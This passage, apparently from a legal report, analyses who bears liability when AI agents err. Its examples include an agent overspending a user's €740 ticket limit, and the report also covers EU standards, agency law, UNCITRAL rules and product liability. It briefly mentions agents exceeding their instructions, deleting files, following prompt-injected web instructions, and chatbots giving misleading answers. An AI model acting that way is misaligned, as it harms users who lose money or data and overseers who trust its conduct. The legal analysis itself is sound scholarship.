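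The companies that help write the standards also bear the cost of strict rules. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry's role in writing the standards and the wide discretion the Act gives providers could together weaken the limits on agents. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was not making sure the AI standards were developed through a transparent, inclusive and accountable process.

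The Ombudsman rejected the main charge on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she also suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. Consumer groups have some influence. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, took part in drafting EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

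Taking part requires time and money, though, and even reading the drafts can be expensive. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in a case about toy safety, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The ruling helps people read the finished standards, but not while they can still influence them.

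The Ombudsman's decision concerns how the Commission supervises the process, so it does not answer the criticism that the results may be too weak. The strongest evidence for that criticism is the risk-management draft, which lets each provider set its own level of acceptable risk. Engineers at an AI company are well placed to decide how an agent should check a spending limit, but they are no better qualified than anyone else to decide how many people may lose a job interview because of an agent's mistake, and their company has a direct interest in the answer. Public authorities could set the acceptable level of risk for the most serious uses and require providers to publish their test results, while leaving the choice of technique to the engineers.

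## Who is bound by a contract an agent makes

Whether Ana must keep the €740 ticket depends on contract law, not on certificates or company policies. EU consumer law leaves the formation and validity of contracts largely to the member states. In most countries, Ana is probably bound, because the law treats the agent as her tool. Her best claim is then against the company that sold her the agent.

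### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. If Ana asks a friend to bid for a car at an auction and the friend wins, the contract is between Ana and the seller. Both the agent and the principal must be able to hold rights and owe duties, so a company can fill either role but software cannot.

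The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument, even if nobody anticipated the fault. In a 2012 case about an airline's booking system, Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly held that a declaration sent by computer comes from the person or company using the computer.

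Lawyers still compare AI agents with human ones, using three ideas from agency law.

| Idea | When it binds the principal | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants the act | Ana's instruction and the permissions she set |
| Apparent authority | The principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority | An employer lets its purchasing agent place large orders for months, then lowers the limit without telling the supplier |
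| Ratification | The principal knows the material facts and accepts an unauthorised act afterwards | Ana reads the booking confirmation and takes the flight |

The comparison is useful because it draws attention to what the other party knew. A supplier has little excuse for accepting an order above an employer's spending limit if it knows the limit, but it cannot be expected to guess one that the employer kept secret.

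It works less well for actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believed. Courts have no settled way to apply that test to a language model. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty and care, and is normally liable to a third party for claiming authority that the principal never gave. If a human travel agent booked the €740 ticket without authority, the airline could claim its loss from the travel agent. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Ana, the airline or the agent provider must bear the loss.

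Treating software as a tool is also harsher on users. In 2011, the German court dismissed a buyer's claim against a woman whose husband had offered catering equipment through her eBay account without her permission. It held that failing to protect her login details was not enough to bind her. If her own software had made the offer by mistake, she would probably have been bound unless she could cancel the contract under the rules on mistake.

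### Rules for automated contracts

Under Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The term covers programs that start or answer a transaction without human review. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Every US state except New York has enacted this 1999 model statute.

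Section 14 prevents a party from escaping a contract just because software made it. It leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, and it has no rule for an agent that does not follow its instructions. The Act's section on errors lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, but it does not cover mistakes made by their own program. The drafters' comments treat a program as its user's tool. The drafters also foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it did.

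The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The rule applies even if another company operates the system, so Ana's purchase would be attributed to her and not to the agent provider.

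Article 8 is an optional exception for countries that want one. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

According to UNCITRAL, the exception can cover programming errors, interference by outsiders, and surprising results from a system that works as designed. A purchase caused by hidden text on a web page could therefore qualify, but only if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

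The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, goes further to protect consumers in its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, published in May 2025. The rules separate the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from the contract the assistant helps to make with a seller. Marie Jull Sørensen, who helped write the rules, explained their main safeguards at an event described in the Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm a transaction, object to it or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when those actions depart from reasonable expectations.

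At the same event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this was fair to sellers when an assistant behaves unpredictably. The concern is reasonable, because an airline that received an ordinary order could lose the sale through a fault in software it did not choose or control.

Businesses can agree by contract when an agent's orders bind them, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for this. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders 10,000 parts when the factory needs 1,000. The parties could define an order as unexpected if it exceeds limits written into their contract, if neither side could reasonably expect it, or if it departs from the settings the manufacturer chose. One version releases the manufacturer from an unexpected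 order only if it promptly notifies the supplier. Limits in the contract are the clearest for the supplier, since it may be unable to see the manufacturer's settings.

| Text | Where it binds | Effect of an unexpected purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 14 | 49 US states and Washington, D.C. | Left to ordinary contract law |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Only in countries that enact it | The user is normally bound; Article 8 is an optional exception |
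| European Law Institute's consumer rules | Nowhere | The consumer may not be bound |
| Draft terms for businesses | Between businesses that agree to them | Depends on the version they choose |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel.

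Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt declined.

The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the company was responsible for everything on that site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

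In February 2024, the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on the chatbot's false statement. It did not find that the chatbot had agreed to a discount, and its decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal's reasoning applies readily to a seller's AI agent. If an airline's agent told Ana that a non-refundable ticket was refundable, the airline would struggle to avoid liability by blaming the software.

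The Air Canada case helps Ana less when her own agent makes the mistake. The airline could use it against her by arguing that everyone is responsible for the software they use. But Air Canada chose what to put on its website and could test it, while Ana cannot inspect her agent. That difference better supports holding her provider responsible than making the airline take the ticket back.

### Quoine v. B2C2

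Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. A company called B2C2 traded on it using a program that placed orders without human involvement. On 19 April 2017, the following happened:

1. Quoine had failed to update parts of its system, so its own trading program could not obtain prices from other exchanges and stopped creating new orders.
2. Few orders remained on the exchange. Its software calculated that some customers who traded with borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral, and began to buy the cryptocurrency Ether for them to close their positions.
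3. B2C2's program also lacked enough market data, so it used a fallback price of about 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, roughly 250 times the market rate.
4. The exchange matched the orders. B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. Its terms described completed orders as irreversible, so B2C2 sued. Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because the customers on the other side had made a mistake and B2C2 knew about it.

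In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held by four votes to one that Quoine had broken its contract. The majority noted that the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and had no knowledge of their own. It therefore examined what B2C2's programmer had known or believed between writing the program and the trades. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short, not to exploit other traders' mistakes. The customers' mistake was also about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades.

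Judge Jonathan Mance disagreed. He said the court should have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and that any such trader would have recognised a serious error.

Under the ruling, even an absurd price does not necessarily undo a sale. Ana's €740 ticket is a much weaker case for mistake, because airlines sell tickets at that price every day. But the majority's test is hard to apply to a language model, because the model may choose different fares on two attempts and the engineers who trained it had no intention about Ana's trip. Mance's question would be easier to answer, because it does not require a court to find the relevant programmer.

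### Whether Ana must keep the ticket

The airline received a normal order and could not see the €300 limit in Ana's chat with the agent. Under the tool approach, Ana is bound by the contract, regardless of what she can recover from her bank under payment law.

**Mistake** probably does not release her. In English and Singaporean law, one party's mistake about a term generally matters only if the other party knew of it, and the airline had no reason to suspect one. German law allows a mistaken party to cancel more readily. In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online shop cancel the sale of a laptop that a customer had ordered for €245, because a software fault had changed the intended price of €2,650.

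Ana could likewise argue that her agent garbled her order. The airline would reply that the shop had fixed its price before the fault occurred, whereas Ana left the agent to choose a fare. A bad choice does not normally let someone cancel. Her argument would be stronger if the agent had selected a €290 fare and then submitted the wrong one. Even if she succeeded, German law could require her to compensate the airline for losses it suffered by relying on the booking.

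**The right of withdrawal** does not help her either. EU consumers can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but the Consumer Rights Directive excludes passenger transport and hotel rooms booked for particular dates. If the agent had bought Ana the wrong suitcase, she could have returned it. EU law gives consumers the least chance to correct an agent's mistake when it books travel, which is one of the most common uses for consumer agents.

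**The order button** gives her a better argument. Article 8(2) of the same directive does apply to flights. It requires an online seller to make sure consumers explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay. If the seller uses a button, it must carry clear words such as "order with obligation to pay". If the seller does not comply, the consumer is not bound.

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement or whether the consumer must confirm separately. Ana can argue that she never saw the button and so acknowledged nothing. The airline can answer that it labelled the button correctly and could not know who clicked it. The airline's argument seems stronger if the agent used an ordinary website. It is weaker if the airline built a direct connection for agents, because then there was no button and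 the airline knew that software was placing the order.

### If the airline's agent knew her limit

Suppose instead that Ana's agent writes to the airline's sales agent, "My user has authorised only a refundable ticket under €300." The airline's agent offers the €740 ticket, and Ana's agent accepts.

If both agents were human, the airline would probably lose, because it could not reasonably believe that Ana's agent had authority to spend €740 after receiving a message to the contrary. Under Article 8 of the Model Law, Ana could reasonably say that she did not expect the purchase, and the airline's own records would show that it should have known this.

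The airline could object that none of its employees read the message. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system, but left the question to judges. If a court looked only at the programmer's knowledge, as the majority did in Quoine, it might find that the airline knew nothing about Ana. This would reward companies for keeping staff out of their sales process. Article 8 makes that result easier to avoid because it also covers what the airline should have known.

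The wording of the message also matters. "She has authorised only €300" describes a limit on what the agent may accept, while "She would like to pay less than €300" describes a preference, and customers often spend more than they first intended. A signed mandate that the airline has checked would be even better evidence of a limit, because the airline could not dismiss the figure as an opening offer.

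### What Ana can claim from the agent provider

Ana's contract with the agent provider is separate from her contract with the airline. The Model Law does not affect claims against such providers. In the EU, the main consumer rules are in Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content and services. They apply if she pays for the agent and, in many cases, if she provides personal data instead.

The service must match its description and do what consumers can reasonably expect of such a service. Ordinary software can compare €740 with €300 before paying, so the provider would have a weak argument if it claimed that no agent is perfect and that one bad booking does not make the service defective. If the provider supplies the agent continuously, as with a subscription, it normally has to prove that the service met the contract's requirements at the relevant time.

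The directive entitles Ana to have the fault corrected. If that fails, she can claim a price reduction or, for a serious fault, end the contract. A refund of part of a €20 subscription would not pay for the ticket, so she also needs damages, which the directive leaves to national law. In Germany, for example, a provider that has broken its contract must generally pay for the resulting loss unless it shows that it was not at fault.

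Damages are usually meant to put the customer where they would have been if the provider had performed the contract properly. Ana's loss therefore depends on which tickets were available and what she does next.

| Situation | Ana's approximate loss |
|---|---|
| A refundable €290 ticket was available, and she takes the flight | €450 |
| A refundable €290 ticket was available, but she has to cancel her trip | €740 |
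| No ticket met her conditions, and she does not travel | €740 |
| No ticket met her conditions, but she takes the flight | Less than €740, because she used the ticket |

The provider can subtract anything she recovers from the airline or her bank. It may also argue that she should have set a spending cap or contacted the airline sooner. Clauses in its terms that limit compensation would have to pass the EU's test for unfair terms.

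### Competing approaches to reform

Lawmakers could leave the law largely as it is. The *Restatement*'s approach needs no special legal status for AI. Under it, users are responsible to third parties for what their software does and can then claim against whoever supplied it. This is predictable for sellers, but a consumer has to sue a technology company to recover a few hundred euros.

Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, has focused more on whether automated assistants can serve consumers well. His *Digital Market Perfection* (2019) examined obstacles such as contracts that are hard to leave, restricted access to data, and deception. Better access to data would help Ana's agent find the €290 ticket, but it would not determine who pays when the agent buys the wrong one.

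Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück and a co-author of the European Law Institute's rules, wants consumer law to change. He finds little guidance in current EU law on how the consumer, the agent provider and the seller should share the risk when an agent exceeds a spending limit. The most urgent gaps concern whether contracts made through agents are valid, how payment duties are acknowledged and how agents are protected from manipulation. Busch suggests stronger design rules for agents that buy without a final human check, possibly including a fresh confirmation for purchases above a certain price. Sellers and agent providers could also build consumer rights into the protocols that agents use, for example through a machine-readable way to withdraw from a contract.

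A mandatory confirmation would have helped Ana more than a rule that shifts the loss to the airline, and the agent provider is best placed to build it. At the European Law Institute's event, however, European Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer warned that some obligations in the institute's model rules could hold back innovation, though he praised the legal certainty the rules offer.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed its main reform of consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would prohibit any trader from designing an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A web page with hidden instructions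 for software could distort a consumer's spending through their agent, even though it deceives no human reader.

Dolejš, in the Czech trade-press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says the proposed Digital Fairness Act regulates shopping agents. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, think it still needs careful study to tell whether the act would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents. The directive that the act would replace expressly leaves the formation and validity of contracts to other laws. If the act does the same, it could improve how companies design shopping agents without settling whether Ana is bound.

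Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal, which would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force. A companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains the rules on withdrawal and the order button. The European Law Institute's project *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* covers both consumer and business-to-business contracts and is due to run until March 2027.

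## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Ana can claim damages from her agent provider because she has a contract with it, but an agent can also harm people who have no such contract. The AI Act gives them no claim for compensation. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the Act, but the victim receives none of the money. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports this criticism from the lawmaker Brando Benifei.

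Injured people therefore have to rely on other laws:

| Route | What the claimant must show | Who may have to pay | Ana's €440 above her limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A broken promise and a resulting loss | The other party to the contract | Recoverable in principle |
| Product liability | A defect, damage and a link between them | Mainly the agent provider and the model provider | Excluded |
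| Negligence | Carelessness that caused damage | Whoever was careless | Often excluded |
| Data protection | A breach of the GDPR that caused damage | The controller, sometimes the processor | Only if the breach caused the overspend |

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page describes its two main tools as a presumption of causality, which a defendant could rebut, and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

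Liability under the proposal still depended on fault. A rejected job applicant, for example, would have had to prove that the employer had ignored the instructions for its recruitment agent and that the rejection caused her damage. The court would then have presumed that the employer's carelessness influenced the agent's ranking, if that was probable. An applicant can hardly prove this influence herself, because it happens inside the model.

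The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would likely withdraw its AI liability proposal because it expected no agreement among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Parliament was also divided over the proposal, which its consumer protection committee had called premature and unnecessary.

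In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal before Parliament. Soares reports that he pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which already cover certain aspects of liability. Only the directive gives victims a right to compensation.

### When the new Product Liability Directive applies

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for certain damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces covers products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the new directive's original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither directive.

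Ana's agent booked her flight in June 2026, so the old directive applies. Lawyers long disputed whether that directive covered software. An agent already on sale can come under the new rules later if it is substantially modified, because it then counts as a new product.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described the position in August:

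| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Complete | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along |
| First steps only | 7, including Austria, France and Ireland |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these countries have probably made progress since, but others will be late. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland will also adopt the rules (Faegre Drinker, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, 2026), but the rest of the UK will not.

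Victims can lose out if a member state is late in transposing the directive into national law, because a private person normally cannot rely on a directive against a company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that is not enough, the victim may have to sue the state for the delay.

### Software as a product and its manufacturers

Software is a product under the new directive, whether it runs on a laptop or on the provider's servers. EU lawmakers added in a recital that providers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. An agent offered at no charge is normally covered too if its provider collects personal data in return. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

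Information is not a product, and this could matter for agents that give advice. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The provider of a clinical agent might compare its agent's advice to that column, but the comparison fails if the agent itself changes the dose on an infusion pump.

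Several companies can be liable for the same damage:

- The agent provider is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product.
- A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.
- The model provider is liable as the manufacturer of a component if a defect in the model made the agent defective.
- A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability.
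- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

The victim can demand the full amount from any company that is liable, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A deployer that only uses an AI agent is not one of these companies, so a person harmed by an employer's AI agent needs a different claim against the employer.

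Tools from other companies are harder to classify. An agent provider is liable for a defective tool that it supplied or approved, but according to the recitals, making a connection technically possible does not count as approval. If Ana connected an obscure file-cleaning tool herself, the provider would probably not be liable for a defect in that tool. She could still argue that an agent is itself unsafe if it lets any tool delete files without a check.

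### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider factors such as its instructions, foreseeable use, ability to keep learning and the other products it is likely to work with. Poor performance alone does not make a product defective, so an agent that never finds a suitable hotel is not defective in this sense, though supplying it may breach a contract.

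Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, such as an AI agent, remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" does not remove this liability, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

It is much less clear how many mistakes make an agent defective. An agent that wrongly deletes one file in a million may make fewer mistakes than its user. A court could compare it with a careful person, with rival agents, or with the same agent plus a cheap safeguard, such as a recycle bin. The last comparison seems the most practical because the court would not have to choose an acceptable error rate. The directive does not specify which comparison to use, but under it the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

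One judgment may help many claimants. Courts can find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and every user of a software version has the same code. The provider could reply that a language model's output varies from run to run, but that would be a weak defence if the fault was a missing confirmation step.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The evidence is usually in the provider's logs, but a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the provider to disclose it. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the material in an understandable form, which is useful if the log contains thousands of tool calls.

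If certain facts are established, the court presumes others, although the defendant can rebut each presumption.

| Established facts | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The provider withholds its logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | A clinical agent injures a patient and lacks a legally required safeguard |
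| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | An agent told to rename photographs deletes them |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causal link | A known deletion fault, and missing files |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The cause lies somewhere inside the model |

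The AI Act can indirectly affect compensation because, under the rule on safety breaches, a breach of its high-risk requirements can support a presumption that a product is defective. Lawmakers specifically mention products that lack legally required logging. But the high-risk requirements do not apply yet and will not cover most consumer agents. Where no law requires a log, a missing log does not trigger this presumption. A provider with poor records might therefore do better in court than one with good records that show a fault.

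The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult could correct this. According to the recitals, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works, or why its workings make the causal link hard to prove. She only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Faegre Drinker notes that the Swedish and Finnish drafts go further by omitting the word "excessive". Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that Sweden regards the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although EU lawmakers wanted to avoid that.

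### The manufacturer's defences

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates within their control. Most agent providers can update their products at any time, so few will benefit from this defence.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Finland's draft law omits this defence, while Germany and several other countries are keeping it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Engineers have known about prompt injection for years, so a provider would struggle to use this defence after such an attack, even if nobody can reliably prevent one. The attacker's involvement does not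 reduce the provider's liability to the victim.

The model provider has a further defence if the agent's design caused the defect. It could argue that the model was a safe component until the agent provider let it delete files permanently without asking.

A victim may receive less compensation if she was careless, for example by failing to install a safety update. The provider cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes her under the directive. She normally has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim usually expires ten years after the product went on the market.

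### Ana's overspend and her family photographs

The directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. Ana's €440 is pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from any of these harms, so the new directive would not cover it even if it applied to her agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies that sell agents must likewise pay for harm to people but not for lost money. It adds that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their agents cause.

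Suppose instead that Ana buys a new agent in 2027 and asks it to remove duplicate photographs. It deletes twelve years of family pictures.

1. The agent went on the market after 8 December 2026, so the new directive applies.
2. Her private photographs count as protected data. If she also used some of them in her work as a designer, those would not.
3. Deleting pictures that are not duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The log or the missing files would show the causal link.
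4. The provider has to pay her material losses, such as the bill from a data recovery company. She can claim even a small bill, because the new directive has no €500 threshold for property damage and sets none for data.

She may still receive little compensation. If she can restore the pictures from a free backup, she has no material loss. If they are gone for good, she may have no data recovery bill to claim, and most of their value is sentimental. National law determines whether she receives anything for that sentimental value.

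The directive does not treat a privacy infringement alone as damage, so a claim over Ana's passport details would fall under the GDPR instead. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-material damage from a breach of data protection law. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage does not have to be serious. Ana would have to show that the transfer to the reseller caused her some actual harm.

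### Negligence

A company is liable in negligence if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused damage that the law protects against. The details vary between countries. For example, English and German courts often refuse to compensate pure economic loss between parties without a contract, while French courts do so more readily. If an agent deletes a business's database, the business cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, so negligence may be its only claim against a company with which it has no contract.

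The care required depends on what each company can control. These examples follow from general principles, not from rulings on AI agents.

| Company | Care a court might expect | Example of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Test for dangerous behaviour, disclose known weaknesses, correct serious faults | It keeps quiet about tests in which the model deleted backups |
| Agent provider | Test the whole agent, restrict its tools, require confirmation where needed | It allows permanent deletion without a warning |
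| Deployer | Choose a suitable task, restrict access, supervise, react to warnings | It leaves an agent in charge of a live database after two near misses |

A private user can be negligent too. If Ana's agent had already sent strangers her colleague's address and she then gave it access to more contacts, the colleague could argue that Ana should have known better.

### Whether an unpredictable act breaks the chain of causation

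A provider might accept that it was careless but argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. In negligence, the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens doesn't. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the workers' employer was liable.

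On this reasoning, it is enough that wrongful deletion is a foreseeable risk of giving software permission to delete files. The agent's provider need not foresee which files it will delete or which tool calls will lead to the deletion. The provider has a stronger argument from unpredictability if the harm is of a different kind, for example if a photo organiser gains access to a neighbour's heating system.

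A person's intervention can more easily break the chain of causation. If a criminal hides instructions for an agent on a web page, the provider could argue that the criminal's deliberate act caused the harm. A court might reject this argument if the provider's duty of care included preventing such attacks. Under the Product Liability Directive, the victim of a defective agent does not face this dispute.

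Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. The law does not make anyone liable without fault. According to Humanoid Liability's *AI legislation*, defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the claimant shares the fault, or that they used ordinary care. A company could therefore use much the same facts to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

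The Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper in July 2025 on the liability gaps that autonomous AI could create. The Commission raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality but did not recommend it. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group led by a senior judge, consulted on a draft statement of how existing English law applies. The taskforce concluded in the draft that AI cannot itself be liable because it is not a legal person, but that ordinary negligence principles can deal with harm from AI. The statement is not binding, though it may influence courts.

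### Vicarious liability and Mobley v. Workday

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule requires the employee to have committed a tort, which is a civil wrong such as negligence. An AI agent cannot commit a tort, because software has no legal duties to break.

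An employer is still vicariously liable for harm an employee causes by using an agent carelessly. Courts can also treat the software's output as the company's own act. In 2024, a court in Kiel, Germany, did this in a case against a business information service whose automated system had wrongly announced that a company faced removal from the commercial register. The service could not avoid responsibility by saying that no person had been involved.

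*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a software supplier can become responsible for decisions that its customers would otherwise make. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. He sued Workday for discrimination.

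In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed most of the case to continue. It held that Workday could count as the employers' agent under discrimination law, because Mobley alleged that the employers had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The legal agent is Workday itself, not its software. In May 2025, the court let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

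These rulings did not establish that the software discriminated. They rest on US statutes that extend an employer's duties to third parties acting as its agents, so they would not transfer directly to Europe. But their reasoning applies well to the provider of a CV-ranking agent, because it gives applicants a claim against the company that designed the ranking. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination by itself, so applicants would have to rely mainly on equality law, which is aimed mostly at employers.

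Other US claimants have used product liability. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer after a teenager's death. The parties later agreed to settle. The best-known appeal ruling on an AI agent in 2026, between Amazon and Perplexity, concerned access to websites, not compensation for injury.

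### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took every precaution and, in the strongest versions, even if its product had no defect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants this rule for the developers of the most powerful models when they cause catastrophic harm. The argument in Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) has four main steps:

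1. Victims cannot prove negligence or a defect, because the evidence about design, training and safety choices is inside a few companies.
2. These companies use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can barely test or repair the model.
3. The law already imposes strict liability on unusually dangerous activities.
4. Developing and releasing the most powerful AI is such an activity, so its developers should pay for catastrophes.

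The Product Liability Directive weakens the first premise in Europe, because courts can order disclosure and presume a defect. The second premise describes a real problem for a start-up that builds an agent on a large company's model, though a rule against such contracts would address it more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) also proposes such a rule. The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because it is plausible for a model that can break into computer networks by itself but not for every model behind a hotel-booking agent. This is presumably why the bill covers only catastrophes.

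Another objection is that a rule aimed at model developers may place too little liability on the agent provider, even though the provider chose the agent's tools and permissions. In 2020, the European Parliament instead called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. A victim can find an operator, such as a hospital or employer, more easily than a model developer, but the operator often cannot correct the fault.

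### Risky agents without intentions

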